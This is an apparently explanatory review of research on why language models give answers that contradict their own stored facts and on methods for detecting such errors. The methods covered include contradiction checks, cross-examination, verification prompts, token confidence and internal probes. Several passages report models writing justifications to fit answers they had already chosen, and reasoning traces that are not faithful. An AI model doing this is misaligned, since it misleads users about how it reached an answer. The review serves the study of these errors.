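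These shortcuts are hard to tell apart from knowledge because they often give the right answer. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, and its name often appears near "highest". In the study's pairs of countries, the more popular country had the larger population 68% of the time. But in its pairs of chemical elements, the more popular element had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because familiar elements such as carbon and oxygen have low atomic numbers.

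To separate the effects, Lehmann and colleagues recorded four yes-or-no features of every comparison: whether the larger entity was the more popular one, whether it came first in the prompt, whether co-occurrence favoured it, and whether the model's own numbers put the pair in the right order. For each wording, they counted the comparisons in the rarest of the 16 possible combinations and sampled that many from each of the others. In this balanced sample, popular entities are no more likely than obscure ones to come first or to have accurate numbers. The method discards a lot of data, keeping 3,872 of Qwen3-32B's 18,322 river comparisons and only 90 of its 4,704 country comparisons.

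They measured the effect of each feature $F$ by a risk ratio,

$$RR_F = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid F = 1)}{P(\text{correct} \mid F = 0)},$$

where $F = 1$ means that the feature is present. A ratio of 1 means that the feature makes no difference. If a model is right 60% of the time when popularity favours the correct answer and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio is 1.5.

The order of the names was the strongest shortcut in every model. The ratio for order was almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, so the model was about twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model preferred. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. The ratio for the models' own numbers increased with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest models. In most of the smaller and mid-sized models, order mattered more than these numbers.

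Risk ratios are safer for comparing features within a model than for comparing models. A gain of 20 points gives a ratio of 1.5 if accuracy starts at 40%, but only 1.33 if it starts at 60%. The evidence for order is better than for the other two shortcuts, because the researchers could swap two names without changing anything else. They couldn't change how well known a river was, so some unmeasured property of well-known entities might account for the small effect of popularity.

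A similar pattern appears when the prompt supplies the numbers. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Errors were most common when one quantity had the larger numeral and the other had the larger unit, and these differences nearly cancelled out. For near ties in metric lengths, the numeral and unit cues explained 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences, while the true difference in length explained 2%. This contrast is partly due to near ties hardly differing in length, but it suggests that the model wasn't converting both quantities to the same unit and comparing the results.

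### Which side of a contradiction is wrong

Lehmann and colleagues next asked whether shortcuts could predict the models' individual choices. They trained a logistic regression to predict, from popularity and co-occurrence, which entity a language model would choose. They trained it separately for each model, wording and attribute, so the regression could also learn a model's preference for the first or second name. For the smallest language models, the regression predicted choices better than the numbers the models themselves gave. For larger models those numbers became more predictive, although the shortcuts alone still predicted 65% of Qwen3-32B's choices on average.

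Each comparison then fell into one of four groups, depending on whether the choice agreed with the model's numbers and with the shortcut prediction.

| | Choice agrees with the model's numbers | Choice contradicts the model's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice agrees with the shortcuts | Almost always right | Mostly wrong |
| Choice contradicts the shortcuts | Mostly right | Rare |

The Bega River (256 km) is longer than the Mystic River (113 km), but co-occurrence favours the Mystic. If a model gives roughly correct lengths for both but names the Mystic as the longer, its answer belongs in the top right of the table. In that group, the model's numbers and the shortcuts favour different entities, so exactly one of them is right. The numbers are usually right, so a choice that follows the shortcuts is usually wrong.

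A person checking a model doesn't need to know which shortcut it took. The contradictions a check can find are all in the right-hand column. Excluding those of the smallest model, whose choices were often erratic, most are in the "mostly wrong" group. This is the closest evidence that such a contradiction marks a wrong comparison. However, Lehmann and colleagues did not test an error detector. They didn't measure what share of wrong comparisons such a check would catch or how many correct ones it would flag, or compare it with token-level confidence or sample agreement.

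Contradictions also tend to occur where the numbers are least reliable. Models were more likely to follow shortcuts when their numbers were inaccurate, varied between wordings or lay close together, and this tendency was strongest in the largest models. Using a shortcut can be sensible when the numbers are unreliable. But if models get better at using shortcuts only in those cases, a larger share of the remaining contradictions will probably come from unreliable numbers rather than bad comparisons.

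Agreement between a model's choice and its numbers doesn't prove that the model used the numbers, either. The researchers took the comparisons in which the choice, the numbers and the shortcuts all agreed, and swapped the order of the two names. In almost every model, about 30% of the choices stayed the same although the shortcut prediction had changed, which suggests that the models used the numbers to make them. In the small and mid-sized models, many other choices changed with the order and contradicted the numbers, which a single prompt would not have revealed.

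### Thinking before answering

The three Qwen3 models can reason before they answer, and the researchers gave them up to 1,024 tokens to do so. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by nearly as much. In the balanced sample, all three shortcuts lost almost all their influence on the 8B and 32B models, but order still strongly influenced the 1.7B model.

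Reasoning made contradictions rarer, but the remaining ones were less informative. When a reasoning model's answer still followed the shortcuts and contradicted its numbers, the answer was right about half the time. Such a contradiction still proves that one side is wrong, but trusting the numbers is then about as accurate as choosing at random. The argument that contradictions expose unused knowledge is therefore weaker for current models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which reason by default.

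The comparison was somewhat unfair, though, because the models had supplied the numbers without reasoning. Qwen3-8B put the heat of the Dragon's Breath pepper at 1 million Scoville units when asked separately and at around 2.5 million in its reasoning. The true figure is 2.48 million. In all three of the reasoning traces that the paper prints, including the one about the Breg and the Krka, the model ordered the pair correctly, while the numbers it gave separately implied the wrong order. The numbers might be more useful if the model could reason about them as well, but the study didn't try this.

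The researchers read a sample of traces and found that models often seemed to settle on an answer before recalling any numbers, then produced numbers that supported it. In other traces, the model gave different numbers from those it had given separately, skipped the reasoning or ran out of tokens. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also found that models sometimes gave the same film different release dates depending on which way round a comparison was worded. Numbers are therefore more useful as a check if they come from a prompt that doesn't mention the comparison.

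### Cross-examination

Researchers used related questions to expose false claims before reasoning models existed. In Cohen, Hamri and colleagues' *LM vs LM* (2023), one model makes a claim and another cross-examines it. The examiner asks questions about the claim, follows up on the answers if necessary, and then judges the claim correct or incorrect. The same model can play both roles with different prompts.

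One claim was that Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. The examiner asked for the children's birth order and then who came second, which amounts to checking a claim against a listed ordering. (Susan is the second oldest.)

With GPT-3 as both examiner and examinee, cross-examination caught 65–70% of false claims on four sets of factual questions, and 71–82% of the claims it rejected were false. Rejecting claims when the probability of the answer's tokens fell below a threshold caught 70–86% of false claims, but only 39–61% of the rejected claims were false. Cross-examination had the higher F1 score on all four sets. However, it took far more computation, with more than six questions per claim on average, and the score it was compared with was a simple one, the product of the tokens' probabilities.

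Contradictions may not explain this success. The examiner had the same knowledge as the model it was questioning, so it may have judged some claims from that knowledge and ignored the answers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that settling this would take further analysis. Leaving out the follow-up questions barely changed GPT-3's F1 score for a single examination on three of the four datasets, so most of the benefit came from the first round of questions.

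They also read 96 examinations to see why some had failed. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model being questioned had given at least one false answer. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices and repeated the number when the examiner asked. An octahedron has six, but nothing in the exchange contradicted the claim.

*Cross-Examiner* (2025) bases its verdict more closely on contradictions. It extracts individual statements from a model's explanation and turns them into yes-or-no questions, each paired with the answer the model would have to give to be consistent. It then compares the model's actual answers with the expected ones, so a mismatch identifies a specific contradiction.

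### Hallucination snowballing

GPT-4 once answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it answered no. The second answer was correct, because 9677 is prime. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) used the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where an early error leads a model to make further false claims that it can identify as false when asked about them separately.

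The researchers traced the problem to the order in which the models wrote their answers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, even when the question required several steps of reasoning. The models therefore gave an answer before working through those steps, and then wrote an explanation to match it.

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions, on whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 83%. When the researchers asked each model about its false justifications in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 97% for invented flight connections to 37% for false factorisations.

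These rates may overstate how well the models could tell true claims from false ones. In the paper's examples, the answer that exposes the false claim is always "no", so a tendency to say "no" would raise the score. The researchers checked only the justifications of wrong answers, so the results don't show how often the models would also have rejected sound ones.

Snowballing of this kind is now largely avoidable. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions reduced ChatGPT's error rate from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. GPT-4 could still recognise the false claims behind 55 of its 58 remaining mistakes. Arcuschin and colleagues found that newer models sometimes took illogical shortcuts in their reasoning on hard mathematics problems, and classified the same steps as illogical when asked in a separate session.

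### Recall in stronger models

The largest models in the study of entity comparisons had only 32 billion parameters, but there is evidence that much stronger models also fail to use facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counted the fact as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model had to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

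GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Part of this gap comes from the strict rule that a model must answer all four questions correctly. The original passages also contained about 100 words of context, which an ordinary follow-up question wouldn't provide, so such a question may not bring out everything a model has stored.

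Changing the format of a question can help reveal what a model knows. Nearly all the models did worse on questions in the reverse direction when they had to produce an answer, but these questions were no harder when the models could choose from four options. Lehmann and colleagues found roughly the opposite, with models doing worse when choosing between two entities than when producing numbers. Neither format is always the better source of facts, which is a reason to ask in both and compare the answers. The task also matters. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often fail to challenge a false statement when a user asks for study material about it, even if they can identify it as false when asked directly.

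Writing out related facts can also help a model recall the one it needs. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers gave it the list with the tenth king removed. Listing items in order may therefore improve a model's answers as well as expose contradictions in them. However, some of the benefit of reasoning does not depend on the facts it lists. On one set of questions, the model's accuracy was 21% without reasoning and 26% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times.

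Responses with false facts in their reasoning were less likely to reach a correct answer. On a set of simple questions about people, places and works, responses were correct 71% of the time when all their stated facts were true and 32% of the time when at least one was false. On a harder set, the figures were 41% and 26%. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared responses to the same question.

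## Methods that write out a timeline or explanation and then check the reasoning

Developers can also make a listed ordering part of how a model answers. Bazaga, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Over Time*, did this for questions about time. Their method, TISER, gives the model a question and some dated facts, and a single prompt tells it to:

1. Reason through the question.
2. Put the relevant events in order on a timeline.
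3. Compare the reasoning with the timeline and look for errors.
4. Correct the reasoning, going back to step 1 if necessary.
5. Give a short answer.

One of the paper's examples asks which came first in a fictional person's life, birth in 1948 or marriage in 1970. The model gave both dates correctly in its reasoning but chose the marriage, calling it "a significant relational milestone". The timeline put 1948 before 1970. The model identified the contradiction when it reflected in step 3, and chose the birth in its second round of reasoning.

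A timeline helps only if it leaves one possible answer. In another example, the supplied facts listed a footballer with the New York Red Bulls in 2006–2007 and the Seattle Sounders in 2007–2008, and the model was asked for his team in May 2007. It copied the dates correctly, chose the Red Bulls, and judged that answer correct in its reflection. The answer key lists the Sounders, but the timeline is consistent with either team.

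### Prompting and training

Bazaga and colleagues tested TISER on five sets of questions and scored it by exact match, the share of answers identical to the answer key. The table gives the mean of the five scores, which in a few cases differs from the average printed in the paper.

| Exact match (%) | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, direct answer | 78.5 | 52.3 | 25.2 |
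| No extra training, TISER prompt | 81.8 | 55.2 | 29.1 |
| Trained on questions and answers, direct answer | – | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Trained on TISER examples, direct answer | – | 56.3 | 60.1 |
| Trained on TISER examples, TISER prompt | – | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The prompt alone helped little. Nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's gain came from one set of invented life stories, and its scores on the other four sets rose by 1 to 3 points. Mistral-7B's scores fell on three of the five sets, and its average rose only because its score on one set went from 0.1 to 36.8. The direct answers were about three tokens long and contained no reasoning, so even GPT-4o's gain may come from reasoning before answering rather than from the timeline and check in particular.

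The large gains came from training the two smaller models on about 61,000 worked examples that GPT-4o wrote in the TISER format. It is less clear whether these gains show that the models learned to detect errors. Removing the reflection lowered the trained Qwen model's average from 91.1 to 80.0. Removing the timeline lowered it to 82.3, and removing the initial reasoning lowered it to 83.1, so the reflection mattered most, though not by much. The reflection was also the longest part, about half of the text, so removing it left the model the least text in which to reason.

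The way the researchers made the training examples is a stronger reason for doubt. The prompt gave GPT-4o the correct answer in advance, and the researchers discarded any example that still ended in a wrong one. The initial reasoning in these examples is probably right most of the time, so the reflection has little to correct. The models may also have learned the conventions of the answer keys from training. The paper prints two questions about footballers who changed clubs during the year asked about, and both times the answer key gives the later club.

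The models learned something more general, because the trained Qwen model also improved on an unfamiliar test about invented entities. With the TISER prompt, it scored 68.5%, compared with 22.5% for the untrained model. But the paper doesn't report how often the reflection changed an answer, or how often the change was an improvement. The results are therefore better evidence that training models to write out ordered reasoning helps than that reflection detects errors.

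Two newer methods compare the answer with the supplied text. *NeSTR* (2025) requires each answer to follow from at least one supplied fact and revises the reasoning if it doesn't. *AdapTime* (2026) has the model find sentences that support its answer and reconsider if it can't. In both methods, the model still makes the comparison itself, but it checks its answer against text that its own earlier reasoning didn't produce.

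### Sorting events from memory

TISER's questions include the dates. A model that has to remember the dates may get the timeline wrong even if it can date every event on it. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 for the years of many twentieth-century events and kept one correctly dated event for each year of the century. They then asked it to sort shuffled lists of these events, with 20 lists of each length.

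| Events in the list | Lists in exactly the right order | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 20 | 0% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 17% |

The last column follows from the Kendall's τ that the paper reports. The share of perfect lists falls sharply between 2 and 20 events, but the share of misplaced pairs hardly changes between 5 and 20. A longer list has more pairs and so more chances for a mistake. The last column matters more for checking pairwise claims against a list. For lists of up to 20 events, it is below the 10% error rate assumed in the earlier illustration.

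These results don't show that lists are more accurate than direct comparisons. GPT-4.1 ordered all 20 two-event lists correctly, but a model with a 6% error rate would have a 29% chance of doing the same. Wider gaps between events helped only slightly. When most events were at least 50 years apart, GPT-4.1 ordered 55% of five-event lists and 20% of ten-event lists perfectly.

The researchers also used US presidents, leaving out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because their terms were not consecutive. GPT-4.1 made more ordering errors on random selections of 20 presidents than on all 43. In 95% of trials with the full list, it added names that weren't in the prompt. These were always presidents, so they must have been Cleveland or Trump. The model was apparently reproducing a memorised list, which would explain why a random selection was harder. Across all lengths, it left out at least one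 name in 42 of 200 trials, so a checking program needs to confirm that every name is there.

Reasoning removed almost all of these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ordered every list of presidents correctly when it could reason at length first, but without reasoning its share of perfect lists fell as the lists got longer, much as GPT-4.1's did. GPT-5 made no mistakes at medium or high reasoning effort and got one list wrong at low effort, but at minimal effort its accuracy fell on longer lists, like that of the older models. In a printed example of Claude's reasoning, the model wrote out the presidents' terms of office and marked the names that weren't in the prompt before giving its list. This is close to TISER's procedure, although the prompt contained no instruction to work this way.

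The presidents are an easy test because their order is well known. The researchers didn't report results with reasoning for the twentieth-century events. In a later test, Claude, using reasoning, put the 15 presidents born in Ohio or Virginia in the correct order in 82 of 100 trials.

### Checking a draft without seeing it

In TISER, the model checks its reasoning with that reasoning still in the prompt. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes a "factored" method in which the model answers the checking questions without its draft in the prompt, because a false statement in the draft would make the same statement more likely in the check. Suppose a draft wrongly includes Michael Bloomberg in a list of politicians born in New York. If the draft is in the prompt when the model checks Bloomberg's birthplace, the model may repeat New York. If the prompt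 contains only the question about his birthplace, the draft can't influence the answer, and the model may correctly answer Boston.

The paper also reports that models usually answered the individual checking questions more accurately than they had stated the same facts in a long draft. So when an answer contradicts the draft, the error is more likely to be in the draft.

The method works less well for reasoning than for separate facts. Samanta and colleagues tested the factored version with eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of problems. Average accuracy rose from 18% to 25% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but fell from 71% to 63% on arithmetic word problems and from 79% to 76% on commonsense questions. Over all six sets, it rose only from 45.6% to 46.3%. One likely reason is that a step in a calculation often can't be checked alone, as a birthplace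 can, because it makes sense only with the steps before it.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a recent variant of the method that relies less on the model's memory. The system answers the checking questions from retrieved documents, fetches more documents when its confidence is low, and flags the claims it can't verify.

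### Answering before and after reasoning

In 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) shows that the answer could depend on whether the model gave it before or after its reasoning. When asked for the answer first, Claude chose 9.11. It then correctly wrote that 9.9 has the larger first decimal and equals 9.90, but still concluded that 9.11 was larger. When it reasoned first, it chose 9.9. In the answer-first case, as with hallucination snowballing, the model wrote an explanation to fit the answer it had already given.

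Xie turned this into a check in which the model answers each question twice, once before reasoning and once after. In reflexive prompting, the model then sees both responses and decides on a final answer. Xie tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The two answers matched on 66–90% of questions, depending on the model and the question set.

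Reviewing both responses raised average accuracy across all models and sets slightly, from 75.5% with the ordinary prompt to 77.2% with reflexive prompting. But a simple vote among the ordinary, answer-first and reasoning-first prompts reached 77.1% with the same number of model answers. The gain therefore seems to come from having several answers, and examining why they differ adds almost nothing. When all three prompts led to the same wrong answer, the model almost always accepted it during the review.

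A disagreement between the two answers also doesn't show which one to trust. Reasoning first gave better results on a broad test of academic knowledge (82% against 77%) but slightly worse results on questions that invite popular misconceptions (71% against 72%). One of those questions asks when you should watch out for vampires. Claude chose the option that vampires aren't real when it answered first, but when it reasoned first, it discussed vampire folklore and answered that you should watch out at night.

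### Finding the faulty step

Ordinary chains of thought lack clear divisions, which makes it hard for a model to find where to restart when correcting faulty reasoning. In Samanta and colleagues' method, Thought-ICS, the model writes one step at a time and marks where each step ends. If a check rejects the final answer, the model receives its numbered steps and identifies the first faulty one. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

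In one problem, a known share of fast-moving particles survives to reach a detector, and the model must find how fast they must travel for twice as many to survive. Its first solution was wrong, and it picked step 10 as the mistake. It rewrote the solution from that point and got the same wrong answer, because the real mistake was an inequality it had set up backwards in step 6. On its next attempt it picked step 6, rewrote the solution from there and got the right answer.

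The divisions made errors easier to locate. Thought-ICS went back far enough to remove the first error in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% for a version that had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text. These figures are approximate because they rely on three stronger models to locate the first error, and all three agreed in only 51% of cases. When going back did remove the first error, the next attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed.

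The headline results are harder to interpret. Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20–40 percentage points when an outside source told the models whether each answer was correct. But a model that can retry until its answer is marked correct will improve by guessing, especially on multiple-choice questions. With this feedback, Llama's 3-billion-parameter model went from 20% to 63% on graduate-level science questions. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work through repeated attempts rather than genuine self-correction.

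Without outside help, the models' checks did more harm than good, making 10.9% of correct answers wrong and correcting 6.2% of wrong ones. The researchers therefore added a safeguard that restores the original answer if the model reports an error but can't find it, or if it runs out of attempts. Most of the improvement over an ordinary chain of thought came from having the model write in separate steps, before any checking. Averaged over all eight models and six sets of problems, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 52.2% with separate steps, then to 53.5% after self-correction with the safeguard.

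Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, locate the point to change without asking the model for its opinion. Their method first has the model solve a problem and write several paraphrases of it. The program then places the original solution after each paraphrase and computes, at every position, which token the model would now consider most likely. If rewording the problem changes that token, the solution may depend on an accident of wording. For a token $a_i$ and a paraphrase $q$, the score is

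$$\Delta_q(a_i) = \max_t P_i^{q}(t) - P_i^{q}(a_i),$$

the probability of the model's new favourite minus that of the token it originally wrote. If the new favourite has a probability of 60% and the original token 10%, the score is 0.5. The program picks the position with the highest score over all paraphrases, tries ten tokens there and has the model complete each solution for the original problem and for every paraphrase. It chooses the solution whose answer changes least across the different wordings.

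Changing one word in a model's reasoning can be enough to correct its answer. In one problem, 7,000 of 10,000 basketball spectators are men, and the rest are women and children, with five times as many children as women. A model took all 3,000 remaining spectators to be women and calculated that there were 15,000 children, more than the whole crowd. Replacing the word for women with "remaining" at the critical point led the model to the correct answer of 2,500. Earlier research found that such points often differ from where a person would mark the error.

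With Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised accuracy from 77% to 88% on grade-school mathematics and from 31% to 50% on a harder set. Rewriting the solution at a random position gave 82% and 42%, so much of the gain came from rewriting at all, but choosing a good position clearly helped. Comparing answers across paraphrases mattered less, since replacing that step with a majority vote among solutions to the original problem still gave 87% and 48%.

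## The case for token probabilities, and what a second look adds

Most checks described so far need extra text from the model, such as a list, a set of questions or a second solution. Token-level confidence needs none, because the model computes the probabilities while it writes its answer.

On trivia questions, token probabilities predict errors about as well as the model's own confidence ratings do. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 questions and rate its confidence in each answer. The token probabilities distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the ratings.

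### Scoring a short answer

The answers were usually one to three tokens long. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the researchers computed the average log-probability,

$$\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_n}{n},$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the model gave the $i$-th token of the answer after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. Raising $e$ to the power of this average gives the $n$th root of the answer's probability, the length-adjusted score introduced earlier.

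A fluent mistake can score well because each probability depends on the tokens already written. Suppose someone asks a model who wrote "Ode to a Nightingale", and the model gives "Percy" a probability of 30%, more than any other first word. Once it has written "Percy", the words "Bysshe" and "Shelley" may each have a probability of 99%, because they complete the name no matter who wrote the poem. If each word is one token, the answer scores 0.66, although the model gave Shelley only about a 30% chance. (The poet was John Keats.)

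A one-token answer avoids this problem but not a more basic one. The probability reflects how strongly the model associates an answer with the question, and it can associate a wrong answer as strongly as a right one. A model that has firmly learned a popular misconception will repeat it with high probability.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

Gemma gave one answer to each question, so the AUROC of 0.76 comes from comparing correct answers to some questions with wrong answers to others. A score can do well on these comparisons just by being lower on hard questions. A score like that helps decide which questions to double-check, but it doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

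*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates the two abilities by comparing several written-out solutions to each problem. A certainty score based on gaps between logits was higher for the correct solution in 80.1% of pairs when the two solutions were to different problems, but in only 58.3% when they were to the same one. The overall AUROC is an average of the two figures, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind:

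$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}.$$

About 99% of the pairs came from different problems, so the weak result for pairs from the same problem hardly affected the overall figure of 0.799.

When a pairwise claim contradicts a listed ordering, choosing the answer with the higher token-level confidence may be little better than chance. This limits the case for token probabilities, although the contradiction alone doesn't show which answer is right either.

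### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

A long chain of thought contains thousands of token probabilities, and their pattern over time may carry information that the final answer's probability does not. *How Language Models Fail* uses the average and maximum of five uncertainty measures, calculated over the first 128 tokens of each chain, over longer stretches of up to 2,048 tokens, and over the whole chain. A logistic regression trained on the ten numbers from each stretch then predicts whether the final answer will be wrong.

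If the prediction was best partway through the chain and got worse with more text, they called the pattern committed failure and the best stopping place the commitment point. They interpreted this to mean that the model has settled on a wrong path by then and that later uncertainty is mostly noise. If no early stretch did better than the full chain, they called the pattern persistent uncertainty, meaning that the model never settles and its uncertainty builds up to the end.

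The study covered 23 configurations, each pairing a model with all or part of a problem set in mathematics, science or programming. Fourteen showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. The pattern could differ between problem sets for the same model. GPT-4o showed persistent uncertainty on competition mathematics and weak signs of early commitment on graduate-level science questions, while Qwen3.5-122B did the opposite.

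The framework's predictions held in 20 of the 23 configurations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because 14 of those were bound to fit. The researchers classified a configuration as committed when an early stretch predicted failure better than the full chain, which is also what the framework predicts for committed configurations. They measured predictions by PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged over all possible thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and a random one equals the failure rate. Stopping early raised the PR-AUC of the 14 committed configurations by an average of only 0.013, and the improvement was clearly above zero in only a few of them.

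Token probabilities from a single chain were much less informative than sample agreement. On 198 science questions, they reached a PR-AUC of about 0.42 with three models, compared with about 0.78 for agreement among 15 samples. Adding them to sample agreement raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, which could be due to chance with so few questions.

Token probabilities may be more useful for deciding when to take extra samples. With Gemma 4 31B, the researchers could skip sampling on the 30% of questions where the model seemed most confident and still catch nearly all the failures, though there were only about 20 to catch. The researchers also had to train the classifier on answers already marked right or wrong, whereas a check for contradictions needs no answer key.

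### Answer, verify, correct

Kumaran, Patraucean and their colleagues tested what a second look adds in three steps:

1. Gemma answered a trivia question without reasoning and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer, and replied Y or N to say whether the answer was correct.
3. It then saw its verdict as well and gave what it believed to be the correct answer.

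The software always chose the most likely token, so the second answer couldn't differ from the first just because of a random draw.

The researchers asked how well the two confidence scores predicted two different things. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| What the score predicts | Token probabilities | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is correct (all answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
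| Whether the model will flag an answer as wrong (wrong answers only) | 0.481 | 0.737 |

The token probabilities did not usefully predict which mistakes Gemma would flag, but its ratings predicted this fairly well. A second analysis in the paper gave 0.530 for the probabilities and 0.703 for the ratings, which leads to the same conclusion.

However, the bottom row of the table shows only that Gemma's rating of an answer tends to match its later verdict on that answer. It can't show that ratings find more errors, because it covers only wrong answers, and a perfect error detector would flag all of them, leaving nothing to predict. For finding mistakes, the relevant row is the top one, where the two scores are nearly equal. The ratings were better calibrated, though, differing from actual accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for the token probabilities.

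On the second look, Gemma missed most of its errors, endorsing 68% of its wrong answers as well as 98% of its correct ones. When it flagged an answer as wrong, the answer was wrong about five times in six. An endorsement was much less informative, raising the chance that an answer was correct only from 75.5% to about 81%.

Treated as a score with two values, the verdict has an AUROC of (1 + 0.98 − 0.68)/2 = 0.65, well below the token probabilities' 0.76, partly because Gemma answered Y so often. A program that recorded the probability of Y instead of the letter could set a stricter threshold. Under the usual assumptions of signal-detection theory, Gemma's rates of endorsement would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88, but this extrapolates a long way from a single, very lenient threshold. The probability of Y would also be a token-level confidence, taken from the second look instead of the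 first answer.

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that it hadn't produced. For 1,929 of the questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write a plausible wrong answer, a clearly wrong one and an unrelated one. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. This is to be expected, because a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it treats as most plausible.

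The third step raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed, and about a third of the changed answers were correct. Token probabilities can't supply a better answer, so this is a benefit of asking again. But the first prompt didn't allow reasoning, and the second answers often included it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the reasoning itself, whether or not Gemma had detected an error.

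The results only partly carried over to other settings. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed half of its wrong answers on 3,500 trivia questions, and its ratings were again better than the token probabilities at predicting which mistakes it would flag (0.655 against 0.534). Over all its answers, however, the token probabilities predicted its verdicts better (0.750 against 0.703). Gemma's second look was much less reliable on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers analysed the cases involving the label "neutral". In these cases, Gemma rejected 45% of its correct answers, and its ratings predicted which mistakes it would flag with an AUROC of only 0.567.

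### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues explain the trivia results with a distinction from neuroscience. Confidence is first-order if it comes from the same signal that produced the decision, and second-order if it comes from a partly separate evaluation of that decision. They compare this to the difference between recall and recognition, since a person may fail to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. In a language model, token probabilities are the first-order signal. A model that always picks the most likely token has already followed this signal, so the researchers argue that the signal gives it no basis for detecting an error.

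Token probabilities can still reveal errors, and that argument goes too far if it means otherwise. The most probable answer may have a probability of only 30%, which is a good reason to doubt it, and the AUROC of 0.76 shows that such doubts are often justified. But token probabilities can't favour a different answer over the one the model chose.

The researchers looked for the second-order signal in the activations at the line break right after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so at that point it has processed the question and the answer but not the request to check them. A linear probe on these activations predicted which wrong answers Gemma would later flag, with an AUROC of 0.958. The model's verdict was therefore largely determined before it processed the request. The probe also weakly predicted which corrections would succeed (AUROC 0.614), while the ratings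 and the strength of the verdicts did not.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers also replaced the answer in the prompt with an average of many answers, which almost destroyed Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break in a single middle layer brought back about 74% of that ability. Erasing only the activations at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

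Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had already traced Gemma's confidence ratings to the same position. When they copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations explained 38%. The ratings therefore reflect more than the token probabilities. However, they were no better than the token probabilities at predicting whether an answer was correct (AUROC of 0.71 for the ratings and 0.75 for the token probabilities).

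These signals are available only to people who can inspect a model's internals. The same is true of an older score that measures how many of a model's layers already favour its final answer (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*).

### Being right and standing by an answer

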